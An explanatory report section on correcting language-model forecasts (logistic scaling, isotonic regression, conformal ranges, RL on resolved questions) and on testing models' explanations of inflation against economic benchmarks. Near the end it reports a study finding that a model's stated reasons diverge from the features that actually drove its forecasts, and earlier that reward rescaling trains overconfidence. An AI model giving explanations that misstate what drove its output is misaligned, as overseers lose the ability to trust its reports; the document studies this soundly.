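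In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) tried to measure how much information forecasts add beyond the market price, using 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026. Leading language models added almost none, and newer, larger models added no more. Superforecasters added about ten times the study's threshold, but this result comes from the only round for which their answers are public. The study has not been peer-reviewed.

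## Correcting forecasts from their past errors

Recalibration adjusts new forecasts using a rule fitted to earlier errors. The tester first collects forecasts whose outcomes are known, all made by the same model with the same request and tools. They then fit a rule to the errors, such as adding 0.2 points to every forecast, and apply it unchanged to new forecasts. Finally, they score the original and corrected forecasts against outcomes they did not use to fit the rule.

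The last step is needed because a flexible rule can always reduce the errors it was fitted to. Leaving out individual forecasts is not enough if other forecasts of the same outcome stay in the data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) corrects each past forecast with a rule fitted to all the others, and warns that the results may be too optimistic because the data used for fitting still include forecasts of the same question from other dates. With hourly inflation forecasts, the tester should leave out whole months and preferably test on months that came after those used for fitting.

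### Correcting probabilities

The most common rule for probabilities is logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling. It turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected probability *p*′:

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), with *z* = *a* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*

The logarithm is the log-odds of the forecast, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. A slope *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them towards it. The tester chooses the *a* and *b* that give the best average log score on past forecasts.

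Suppose *a* is 1.73 and *b* is 0. A forecast of 70% has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, or a probability of about 81%. If the event happens, the correction improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.04. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.66. So the correction improves the average score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

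The intercept *b* corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall. The three models that Spiro tested overestimated the chance of "yes", so correcting them requires a negative *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, a 50% forecast becomes 38% and a 90% forecast becomes 85%. The size of this bias can depend on the kind of question, so *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also fits a separate shift for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources, with a penalty that keeps the shifts small.

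Isotonic regression corrects forecasts without assuming a particular curve. The tester sorts past forecasts from lowest to highest and replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower observed frequency, the tester merges the neighbouring groups. If events happened 40% of the time after forecasts of 60% and 30% of the time after equally many forecasts of 65%, both forecasts become 35%. As the stated probability increases, the corrected probability either stays the same or steps up. The method can correct more kinds of error than logistic scaling, but it needs more data. If the top group contains only three forecasts and all three events happened, the method will turn similar forecasts into 100%.

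### Forecasts too close to 50%

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system averages ten forecasts from a language model with web search, has a supervising model check disagreements, and then applies logistic scaling. The paper reports that language models hedge, meaning they state probabilities too close to 50%. In one example, OpenAI's o3 calculated a more than 99% chance that a swimming record would survive a typical week, but answered 97% to allow for unknown risks. Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, when it had risen in about 61% of past months. The index rose, but one outcome can't show that 60% was too low.

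The next table gives Brier scores for different corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions in a retrospective test. The uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Slope fixed in advance | Fitted to the other questions in the set | Fitted to a different set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

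The fixed slope of √3 ≈ 1.73, taken from earlier research on combining forecasts, did almost as well as a slope fitted to the same set of questions. When the correction was fitted to a different set, the gain from logistic scaling fell by about half, from 0.0069 to 0.0036, and the gain from isotonic regression almost disappeared.

Alur and colleagues also corrected the superforecasters' median forecasts. The slope that gave the best score was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for their own system, so human forecasts can be hedged too. An average or median of several forecasts is often too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and all of it together would justify more confidence.

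The numerical ranges discussed earlier were too narrow, which is the opposite problem. A model can be too cautious in one kind of forecast and too confident in another, so a tester has to fit a separate correction for each kind.

### Correcting numbers and their ranges

The simplest way to correct a numerical forecast is to add the average past error, but this average is itself uncertain. If *n* unrelated errors vary around their average with a standard deviation of *s*, the correction reduces the expected squared error only if the true bias is larger than *s*/√*n*. With *s* = 0.3 points, that threshold is 0.12 points after six monthly releases and 0.06 points after 24.

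If the forecasts also move too far, the tester can correct them with the fitted Mincer–Zarnowitz regression. With the intercept of 1.5 and slope of 0.5 from the earlier example, an inflation forecast of 4% becomes 1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5%.

To correct the spread, the tester divides each past error by the standard deviation given with that forecast. If the stated uncertainty was right, the root mean square of these ratios is close to 1. If the root mean square is 1.5, the tester makes the next range 1.5 times as wide, which turns the analyst's range of 2.6% to 3.2% into 2.45% to 3.35%.

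### Conformal ranges

Conformal prediction builds a range from past errors without using the model's stated uncertainty or assuming that the errors follow a bell-shaped curve. For a target coverage of 1 − *α*, the range's half-width *h* is the *k*th smallest of the *n* past absolute errors, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 14 past releases and a target of 80%, *k* is 15 × 0.8 = 12. If the 12th smallest error is 0.4 points, the range around a forecast of 2.9% is 2.5% to 3.3%. The method guarantees that

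P(*ŷ* − *h* ≤ *y* ≤ *ŷ* + *h*) ≥ 1 − *α*

as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 15, so it has a 12 in 15 chance of being no larger than the 12th smallest past error. This holds however poor the forecasts are, though poor forecasts produce wide ranges.

The guarantee is less useful when the record is short. For a 95% range, *k* would be 15, but there are only 14 past errors, so the method gives no finite range. It would need at least 19 errors to give one. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all the error records that the tester might have collected. The long-run coverage of a range based on one record of 14 errors typically differs from 80% by about 10 percentage points. Coverage can also average 80% when the ranges include nearly every outcome in calm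 months and few in turbulent ones.

### When inflation surges

Exchangeability fails when forecast errors grow or start to run in one direction. Both happened in 2021, when US inflation ran about three percentage points above professional forecasts. A range based on errors from calmer years would probably have missed actual inflation repeatedly, because the same price pressures continued for months.

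The Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcasts show how much the size of errors can change. According to figures from Alam and colleagues, their root-mean-square error was about 0.31 points from January 2019 to April 2023 and 0.10 from May 2024 to June 2025. If errors are normally distributed around zero, an 80% range fitted to the later period would cover only about a third of outcomes in a period like the earlier one. A range fitted to the earlier period would be about three times too wide for the later one.

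A tester can respond by using only recent errors, but this shortens the record. The tester can instead adjust the range after every release. For a target of 80%, the tester could widen the half-width by 0.08 points after each miss and narrow it by 0.02 after each hit. These changes cancel out when one range in five misses.

A similar method corrects probability forecasts by refitting the correction rule as outcomes arrive. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) adds a randomized step to such a method and proves a limit on its calibration error that holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But the limit applies to averages over many forecasts. A monthly indicator gives only twelve outcomes a year, so an inflation surge could end before the correction adjusts to it.

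### Combining a model with a benchmark

Instead of correcting a model's forecasts on their own, a tester can combine them with the consensus or a market price. Let *m* be the model's forecast and *c* the benchmark. The combined forecast is *c* + *w*(*m* − *c*), where *w* is the weight on the model. As before, let *p* be the forecast minus the benchmark and *s* the outcome minus the benchmark. The weight with the lowest mean squared error on past forecasts is

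*w* = average of *ps* / average of *p*²

By the earlier conditions, the model beats the benchmark on its own if *w* is above ½, and can still improve the benchmark when combined with it if *w* is between 0 and ½.

Alur and colleagues found such a case on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. Their system had a Brier score of 0.126, and the market price had 0.111. The best combination of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106. The 95% interval for the weight was 0.12 to 0.47, but it may be too narrow because the questions came from 322 markets, each used at five dates with the same final outcome. The test was also retrospective, so web searches could return information from after the forecast date, and any such leakage would increase the system's weight. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained later information.

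On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.085 without the market price as an input and 0.075 with it (lower is better), so the price contributed to its forecasts. The price alone scored 0.097. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to the system's forecasts because combining the two gave 0.079, but the forecasts they combined it with were the ones that already had the price as an input.

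The records for economic indicators are still too short to set a weight. The summer test by Zhao and colleagues covers only one month of releases. There, the formula gives *w* = *φ*/*κ*, which is 2.5 for the team of Claude agents and about −0.24 for the single Claude agent. Taken literally, these weights imply departing from the consensus 2.5 times as far as the team did, and in the opposite direction from the single agent. A small weight limits the added error while the record grows. If the model's departures from the consensus turn out to be worthless, a weight of 0.2 adds only 4% as much squared error as using the model's forecast outright.

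### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also use past outcomes to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several forecasts for a question whose answer is available to the training program but not to the model. The program scores each forecast and adjusts the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Because the Brier score is proper, its negative can serve as the reward.

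In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a second experiment, added 100,000 generated questions. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each because repeated passes let it memorize the outcomes. All test forecasts were dated after the last training question had resolved.

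Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. The table shows results before and after training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across ten groups of forecasts, weighted by group size.

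| Study and reward | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025, Brier | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026, Brier | 965 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026, log score | 965 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.043 |

The "after" figures in the first row are averages of seven forecasts per question, so part of the improvement comes from the averaging. The market price scored 0.151 on the same questions, much better than the trained model.

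Part of the improvement in the 2026 study may come from learning how often the answer is "yes". Only 27.0% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave more low probabilities than the original. Those low probabilities would make forecasts less accurate on a set of questions where half of the events happen. But the models also became better at ranking events. When one event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the original model gave the event that happened a higher probability about 72% of the time, and the model trained on the Brier score did so 75% of the time. Logistic scaling with a positive slope can't produce this gain, because it never changes the order of forecasts.

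A proper scoring rule can stop rewarding accurate probabilities if the training method rescales the rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model writes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. On average, the 90% forecast scores better. GRPO, a common training method, divides the differences between scores by their standard deviation for each question, which makes both gaps the same size. The 100% forecast then gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, and the model learns to be overconfident. In the 2025 study, a model trained this way gave probabilities below 10% or above 90% in 39.3% of its forecasts, compared with 7.9% without the division.

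Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, confirmed that the division worsens probability forecasts but found no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. They trained an openly available model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search a dated news archive and forecast each event on several dates. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores cannot be compared with those in the table because they use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2 and many of the questions had more than two possible answers.

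To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues saved the articles it found before and after training and gave both sets to both versions of the model. When both versions read the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06. When the same version read both sets, the articles found after training improved its score by only about 0.015. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than from finding better evidence. Even without any articles, the trained version's score was better by 0.035, which suggests that part of the gain was a general correction of how it states probabilities.

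All three studies trained models on events that had already happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that questions about such events may also appear in a model's original training text, and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by generating about 2,000 new questions a day and rewarding the model only after the outcomes are known. It reports that forecasts improved over time.

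Economic releases alone are too few for this kind of training. Sixteen monthly indicators produce 192 outcomes a year, while these studies used between about 1,000 and 110,000 training questions. A model would have to learn mostly from other events, and only a test on economic releases can show whether what it learned carries over to them.

### Fitting a simulated economy

Economists face a similar problem when they fit a simulated economy to past data. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) simulated the US economy with households whose spending and work follow patterns learned from survey data. They then tried 512 combinations of other parameters, such as how much households value future consumption, and chose the one that best matched output, consumption, debt and other series from 2015 to 2019. They measured the mismatch with a loss that combines errors in levels and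 growth rates.

The simulation includes random events, so the same parameters can produce different paths. The table compares the loss with the initial and fitted parameters.

| Test | Initial loss | Loss after fitting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, paths used for fitting | 1.87 | 1.03 | 45.1% |
| 2015–2019, new paths | 1.96 | 1.31 | 33.0% |
| 2020–2025, new paths | 4.45 | 3.70 | 16.8% |

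The first two rows use the same years and economic data, but the reduction fell from 45.1% to 33.0% because the parameters were partly fitted to random events in the three paths used to choose them. Reporting only the first figure would have overstated the improvement even for those years.

The last row adds a change in conditions, including the pandemic. The fitted parameters reduced the loss by about as much as before, 0.75 compared with 0.65, but the percentage is lower because the initial loss was more than twice as large. If the scale of the loss is the same in both periods, the fitted parameters corrected only a small part of the error after 2019. The simulation also missed the fall in output in 2020. The 16.8% reduction is the best guide of the three to how much fitting helps with future data, although it comes from a single, unusual period.

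### Short records and new models

A short record can leave even the direction of a correction uncertain. Suppose a model's forecasts are all either 30% or 70% and are well calibrated, so the correct slope for logistic scaling is 1. A slope estimated from 14 outcomes has a standard error of about 0.7, so the tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model is underconfident or overconfident. With 100 outcomes, the standard error is still about 0.26. In such cases, a fixed slope or a small adjustment is safer than a fitted rule.

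The record of a model's past errors becomes much less useful when the model is updated, because the new version may hedge less or have a different bias. The tester can't simply rebuild the record by running the new version on past data releases, since many of them may precede its knowledge cutoff. Changing the request or the search tool causes a similar problem. The old correction can be a starting point, but the tester has to check it on new outcomes.

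Recalibration also can't add information that the forecasts lack. Logistic scaling can improve the reliability term of the Brier score but leaves resolution unchanged, because it changes the probability given to each group of forecasts without moving any events between groups. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which tests automated judges of mathematical answers, therefore reports calibration error but does not use it to choose between methods.

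GPT-4 Turbo's live inflation forecasts for later months were nearly constant. A correction could move their level closer to average inflation and add a range of the right width, but an analyst still could not tell from them in which months inflation would rise.

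## Checking explanations of past movements against measured causes

A tester can use past errors to correct forecasts because each data release shows how large the error was, but there is no such record for explanations. For example, the claim that energy was the main reason for April's rise in inflation depends on what the rate would have been without the rise in energy prices, and no agency publishes that figure. A tester therefore needs an estimate of it from another source and a reason to trust that source.

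### Why a correct total does not validate the shares

Suppose a price index rises by 10 points. One model attributes 6 points to energy and 4 to demand, and another attributes 4 to energy and 6 to demand. Both explanations add up to 10, so they fit the index equally well. More months of data don't help if the errors offset each other, because a model that always attributes 2 points too many to energy and 2 too few to demand will still get every total right.

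A wrong total is more informative than a correct one. If the shares add up to 14 when the index rose by 10, at least one share is wrong or the model has left out something that lowered prices.

Effects can also be correct without adding up to the total change. Suppose energy alone would have raised the index by 5 points and demand alone by 3, but together they raised it by 10 because firms pass on costs more readily when customers are spending. Without energy, the index would have risen by 3, so the effect of energy is 7. Without demand, it would have risen by 5, so the effect of demand is 5. Both figures are correct under Holland's definition, although their sum of 12 exceeds the actual rise of 10.

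A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Energy adds 5 points if it comes before demand and 7 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 6. The value for demand is 4, and the two always add up to the total. A model that answers "7" for energy and one that answers "6" can both be right under different rules for dividing the total, so a tester has to specify the rule before comparing them.

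### What each yardstick assumes

For share prices and other financial assets, economists can use an event window, a short period around a scheduled announcement. Zhao and colleagues use the 35 minutes around a data release. The method assumes that no other important news arrives in that time, so it attributes the whole price change to the release. It doesn't work for consumer prices, because the index has only one value a month and too much else happens between values. An event window measures how traders reacted to the news, which may differ from how the news affected the economy.

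Economists have other methods for inflation and GDP. In *All shocks are different*, Bucur and Hill distinguish additive decompositions, whose parts sum to the total, from those that use a model of the economy. Energy's accounting share of the CPI is additive. So is their own split of central-bank reports by topic, which shows how positively or negatively the reports discussed trade or banking but doesn't show what caused a downturn.

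Decompositions based on a model usually start from structural shocks. A structural shock is an unexpected change with a single kind of cause, such as oil supply or monetary policy, as estimated by an economic model. A historical decomposition adds up the effects of all past shocks on the indicator *y* in month *t*:

*y*ₜ = *b*ₜ + Σⱼ Σₖ *θ*ⱼₖ *ε*ⱼ,ₜ₋ₖ

Here, *b*ₜ is the value the model predicts without any shocks, *ε*ⱼ,ₜ₋ₖ is the size of shock *j* from *k* months earlier, and *θ*ⱼₖ is the effect of one unit of that shock after *k* months. Oil supply's contribution is the inner sum for the oil supply shock. For example, an oil shock of size 1 this month might raise inflation by 0.2 points, while a shock of size 2 last month still adds 0.1 points per unit. Oil supply then contributes 0.2 + (2 × 0.1) = 0.4 points. Subtracting this from the published rate gives the model's estimate of inflation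 without the oil shocks.

The parts of a historical decomposition add up to the published value by construction, so the sum is no evidence that they are right. Economists can't observe the shocks and have to infer them from several indicators, and the result depends on the effects they assume each shock has. Suppose the price index rises by 10 points more than expected and the quantity of goods sold by 2. Let *d* be the part of the price rise due to demand and *s* the part due to supply, so that *d* + *s* = 10. If each point from demand raises the quantity by 1 and each point from supply lowers it by 1, then *d* − *s* = 2, and the split is 6 for demand and 4 for supply. If each point from demand instead raises the quantity by 2, then 2*d* − *s* = 2, and the split is 4 for demand and 6 for supply.

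Both solutions reproduce the price and quantity exactly. Both also satisfy the usual sign restrictions, which assume that demand moves prices and quantities in the same direction and supply moves them in opposite directions. Choosing between them requires further assumptions, which the data can't fully test.

Adam Shapiro, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, applies the sign restrictions to each category of consumer spending. If restaurant prices and the quantity of meals sold both rise unexpectedly in a month, his method classifies that month's restaurant inflation as driven by demand, or by supply if they move in opposite directions. Adding up the categories gives a monthly split of overall inflation. The method needs no estimate of how strongly quantities respond, but it assigns each category entirely to demand or supply. It can therefore attribute a rise in restaurant prices to demand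 alone even if higher wages also contributed.

Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard explain US inflation during the pandemic with a small set of equations for wages, prices and inflation expectations. They feed in the actual paths of energy prices, food prices, shortages and the tightness of the labour market, then calculate how inflation would have differed without each one. The calculation assumes that these factors came from outside the system. If strong demand caused some of the shortages, inflation that began with demand is wrongly attributed to shortages.

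A simulated economy is the only one of these benchmarks with known causes. The tester writes the equations, so a program can run the same month twice, with and without an energy shock, and record both of Holland's outcomes. The language model would receive the resulting data, and perhaps invented news reports, but not the equations. It couldn't recall the answer from its training, because the economy never existed. But success would show only that the model can find causes in an economy that follows the tester's rules.

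Apart from event windows and simulations, these yardsticks are estimates from economic models, so a match between a language model and Shapiro's split is partly agreement between models. Their agreement would be better evidence if they make different mistakes. They may, because they have different assumptions: Shapiro's method infers causes from prices and quantities, while a language model infers them from text. This argument is weaker if the text quotes economists who relied on the same decompositions, or if the language model learned about the decompositions in training.

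### Newspaper articles at the Bank for International Settlements

*Parsing the pulse* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from January 2000 to April 2025. GPT-4.1 mini screened the headlines and lead sentences, keeping about 47,000 articles on growth and 28,000 on inflation. GPT-5 mini classified each article by whether it described upward or downward pressure and whether demand, supply or both were responsible. Each article adds 1 to a driver's score for upward pressure and subtracts 1 for downward pressure. The overall index is the sum of these scores.

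The researchers checked 300 classified articles by hand and found an accuracy of 92%. The model got the direction wrong in fewer than 2% of cases. This shows that the model classified the articles much as the researchers did, but it doesn't test whether the journalists were right about the economy.

Kwon and colleagues tested the total against published data. Inflation sentiment followed the main inflationary episodes, although its rank correlations with four measures of inflation are modest, at 0.14 to 0.27 in the charts. Adding the index to a simple extrapolation of CPI inflation reduced the forecast error by 12% six months ahead but increased it by 31% two years ahead. They submitted each article to GPT-5 mini in a separate session to prevent leakage. This keeps one article from influencing how the model reads another, but it can't remove what the model learned in training about the years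 after the article appeared.

In the check of the shares, the demand and supply scores moved broadly in line with Shapiro's split and with shocks that Sandra Eickmeier and Boris Hofmann estimated from many US inflation and growth series. Three of the four comparisons with Eickmeier and Hofmann were statistically significant, and the one for the supply component of inflation was not.

This comparison tests whether the two methods agree on when supply and demand pressures rose and fell, but not whether they agree on the size of the shares. Before comparing the series, Kwon and colleagues rescaled each one to have the same average and standard deviation. The two rescaled supply series could therefore match perfectly even if GPT-5 mini attributed 80% of the movements in inflation to supply and Shapiro attributed 20%.

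Some of the agreement also comes from shared definitions. The instructions for GPT-5 mini defined demand as pushing growth and inflation in the same direction and supply as pushing them in opposite directions, much like the sign restrictions in both benchmarks. Kwon and colleagues report that the demand scores for growth and inflation correlate at 0.78 and the supply scores at −0.55, and treat this as an internal check. A model that followed the definitions would tend to produce these signs even if it misidentified the causes.

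The researchers also compared the monetary-policy score with four series of shocks that other economists had estimated from market movements around Federal Reserve announcements. A one-standard-deviation change in the score was associated with a change of 0.11 to 0.19 standard deviations in the shocks, so the score shared at most about 4% of its variance with any of the series. A low figure is understandable because most news about monetary policy concerns decisions that markets expected.

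The score for one driver, private demand, diverged from its matching data when the US raised tariffs in 2025. The score fell sharply while consumer spending held up. The newspaper may have been wrong about demand, or worried households may not yet have cut their spending. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge a more general problem of circularity, since the index may simply reflect the prevailing view of the economy, which economists and journalists formed from the same published data.

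### Company visits at the Bank of England

Reports of conversations with firms are closer to the decisions that set prices. Bank of England staff regularly visit companies across the UK and write up what they hear about costs, demand and prices. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Rawat (2026), in *Artificial intelligence meets business intelligence*, had 66,820 of these reports from January 2005 to September 2026. To limit the cost, they used GPT-5.4 to read a random third of the reports up to 2025 and all of those from 2026, about 24,000 in total.

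GPT-5.4 scored how much each firm had changed its prices and divided the score among six determinants:

- direct energy costs
- input costs that reach the firm through its suppliers
- labour costs
- demand
- changes in profit margins
- responses to competitors' prices

Anything left over goes into an unattributed category. The instructions allow a contribution only if the report explicitly links the factor to the firm's pricing, so a wage rise that the firm mentions without this link counts as zero.

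Buckmann and colleagues compared the average score with CPI inflation and with scores that Bank staff had assigned by hand. The average score followed CPI inflation closely but varied more from month to month. They had shifted and rescaled it to match CPI inflation, so this comparison tests the timing of movements but not their size. The average score was also highly correlated with the staff scores. It sometimes turned earlier, as in 2016 and 2021, and it fell faster in 2023.

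The evidence for the shares is that they fit the known history, with weak demand dominating during the financial crisis and broad cost pressures dominating during the recent inflation surge. This makes the shares plausible, but GPT-5.4 was also trained on many accounts of both episodes, which could have influenced how it interpreted ambiguous reports. In a stronger test, people would divide the scores for a sample of reports without seeing the model's answers. This would still check only whether GPT-5.4 had correctly interpreted what the firms said.

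The unattributed category is useful because the model doesn't have to invent a cause for every price change. Buckmann and colleagues found that the unattributed part was larger after the financial crisis and during the recent surge, when people most wanted explanations.

### From firms' reasons to national inflation

What firms say about their own prices does not directly show what caused national inflation. *Inflation Drivers in Firms' Words* (Hou, Jiang and Wang, 2026) tries to connect the two with a pricing model. It draws on the Beige Book, in which the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks summarize conversations with business contacts eight times a year. The paper uses GPT-5 to read 3,300 regional reports from January 1990 to April 2024 and record price changes, changes in other conditions, and the stated links between them.

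The causal links contain information that a list of changes would lack. In August 1999, retailers in the San Francisco district reported healthy demand, rising labour costs and falling prices. They said competition and cheaper imports had kept prices down. Without that statement, a reader could not tell why prices fell.

In the pricing model, changing a price is costly, so firms do it only when the pressure exceeds a threshold. The researchers estimate a threshold for each factor from how often firms say the factor changed their prices. They then multiply the pressure beyond the threshold by an estimated coefficient to get the factor's contribution to monthly inflation. The table shows each factor's share of the variation in inflation, calculated as the covariance of its contribution with inflation, divided by the variance of inflation.

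| Period | Demand | Input costs other than labour | Wages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2024 | 5% | 26% | 12% | 57% |
| After 2019 | 14% | 42% | 26% | 18% |

The three factors together account for more than 80% of the variation after 2019. Hou and colleagues used CPI inflation to estimate the model, so this figure measures how well the model fits the data used to estimate it and isn't an independent test. They did check GPT-5's reading independently. In one check, the number of price increases it recorded had a correlation of 0.66 with how often prices rose in separate data on individual prices, but the correlation for price cuts was only 0.31.

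The shares depend on the pricing model, and some are very uncertain. The estimated wage coefficient is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.51, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.8. Since the contribution is proportional to the coefficient, the data are compatible with a wage share from slightly below zero to about twice the 26% in the table.

One result is also hard to reconcile with total inflation. Hou and colleagues write that input costs contributed more than 1% a month on average in the early part of the surge, up to November 2021, but consumer prices rose by only about 0.6% a month on average in 2021. Unless the figures use different units, other factors must have lowered inflation substantially in those months, yet they describe demand as adding to it.

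The order of events is plausible. Firms mentioned weak demand in spring 2020, input costs from March 2021 and wages from June 2021. But these are the causes as firms see them. A restaurant that raises prices because ingredients cost more will name input costs, even if a boom in demand made the ingredients more expensive. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are not necessarily the original causes, and that firms rarely mention monetary or fiscal policy. The small share they found for demand doesn't directly contradict Kwon and colleagues' finding that both demand and supply drove the surge, because the two studies cover different points in the chain of causes.

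### Explaining price moves in prediction markets

Prices in prediction markets change quickly after news, so they may be easier to explain than monthly inflation. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model explain daily price changes on Kalshi and Polymarket. They gave the model the price before and after each change and up to 30 news items from the preceding three days. The model assigned each item a probability of being the cause, and could also answer that none of them was.

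The method assumes that a single event caused each change and that, once recent prices are accounted for, trading in the market did not cause the event. Its three-day window is more than a hundred times as long as the 35-minute window Zhao and colleagues use for share prices, so many more events could explain each change.

Yu and colleagues describe one attribution that looks sound. A contract on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by 0.21 to 0.40 percentage points in December 2025 rose from 69.0 to 84.4 cents. The model attributed the rise, with 95% probability, to an article reporting that the bank would consider the pros and cons of raising rates. The article appeared before the price change, concerned the same decision and was consistent with a rise in the price.

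Another attribution was spurious. A contract on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 32.0 to 22.5 cents and later recovered. The model gave a 75% weight to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat. It often used the same article to explain both rises and falls in other Ethereum contracts. An explanation that fits both doesn't show why a price moved in either direction. Checking for this kind of reuse is easy and doesn't require a measured cause.

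The share of changes attributed to news also depends heavily on the model. The larger of two Qwen models found a news cause for 11.9% of the changes, and the smaller one for 47.8%. Yu and colleagues had no measured causes to show which was closer to the truth.

Instead, they tested whether the attributions helped with prediction. They trained a smaller model on the attributions and had it forecast later price changes without seeing the outcome. On Kalshi changes with a news cause, it predicted the direction correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5. However, the larger Qwen model had selected those cases after seeing the price changes. On all Kalshi changes in the test, the smaller model was right 58.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 56.4%. Predictive success is some evidence that the attributions contain useful information, but a news item can predict a price change without causing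 it.

### GPT-5's revision of April 8

The jump in GPT-5's inflation estimates on April 8, 2026, also has competing explanations. Its hourly estimates of March inflation rose from around 2.7% to about 3%, and its estimates of the PCE price index rose in the same period. The jump came within hours of both the report on petrol stocks, released at 10:30 a.m. New York time, and the Federal Reserve minutes, released at 2 p.m.

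Zhao and colleagues calculated that petrol's weight in consumer spending could account for a revision of about this size. The petrol report is therefore a plausible cause, but the minutes or something else that GPT-5 found online could also have caused the revision. The forecasts made between 10:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. are more useful evidence, because the minutes can't explain a rise before their release.

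Neither publication can have caused inflation in March, which was already over. They could only give GPT-5 information about it.

### Whether a stated reason moved the forecast

A tester can run the missing comparison for the forecast by giving GPT-5 the same request with neither document, with only the petrol report, with only the minutes, and with both. Suppose the average forecasts are 2.7%, 2.9%, 2.9% and 3.0%, respectively. The petrol report adds 0.2 points on its own but only 0.1 if the model already has the minutes, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.15 points. The minutes have the same value, and the two values add up to the full revision of 0.3 points.

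For *n* pieces of information, let *f*(*S*) be the average forecast when the model receives the set *S*. The Shapley value of item *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out item *i*, and |*S*| is the number of items in it. If the model names petrol as its main reason but the petrol report has a Shapley value near zero, the stated reason did not move the forecast. Anesti, Hill and Joseph, of the Bank of England, have applied both input variation and Shapley values to language models.

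The tests need many runs because the number of versions of the request doubles with each added document, from four with two documents to 1,024 with ten. Each version also needs repeated answers. If the answers to one version have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, detecting an effect of 0.05 points takes about 32 answers per version, which gives the difference between two versions a standard error of 0.025 points. The tester also has to switch off web search or restrict it to a fixed collection. Otherwise, the model may replace a missing petrol report with another article on the same subject.

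Changing the input can also change more than the tester intended. Chen and colleagues asked a model to choose between two equally risky projects, one of which was more valuable and therefore the right choice however much someone dislikes risk. As they strengthened the instructions to avoid risk, the model eventually chose the less valuable project. Measurements inside the model showed that the instructions had also changed many unrelated concepts, including one connected with evaluating investments. Similarly, if a forecast changes after someone adds a paragraph about petrol, the cause might be the paragraph's alarmed tone.

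Chen and colleagues made these measurements with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network attached to the language model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, each of which helps represent many concepts. The autoencoder converts them into a much longer list in which most entries are zero and each nonzero entry ideally corresponds to one concept. For Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the longer list had 131,072 entries, called features. The researchers matched 7,278 of these features to 46 economic topics.

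The researchers then estimated how much each topic contributed to a forecast by calculating how sensitive the output was to that topic's features. Given the same news, the model relied most on features for financial markets when forecasting corporate bond rates, and on features for corporate finance when forecasting business investment. The researchers found large discrepancies between these contributions and the reasons the model gave. They concluded that the model's explanations don't reliably show how it reached an answer.

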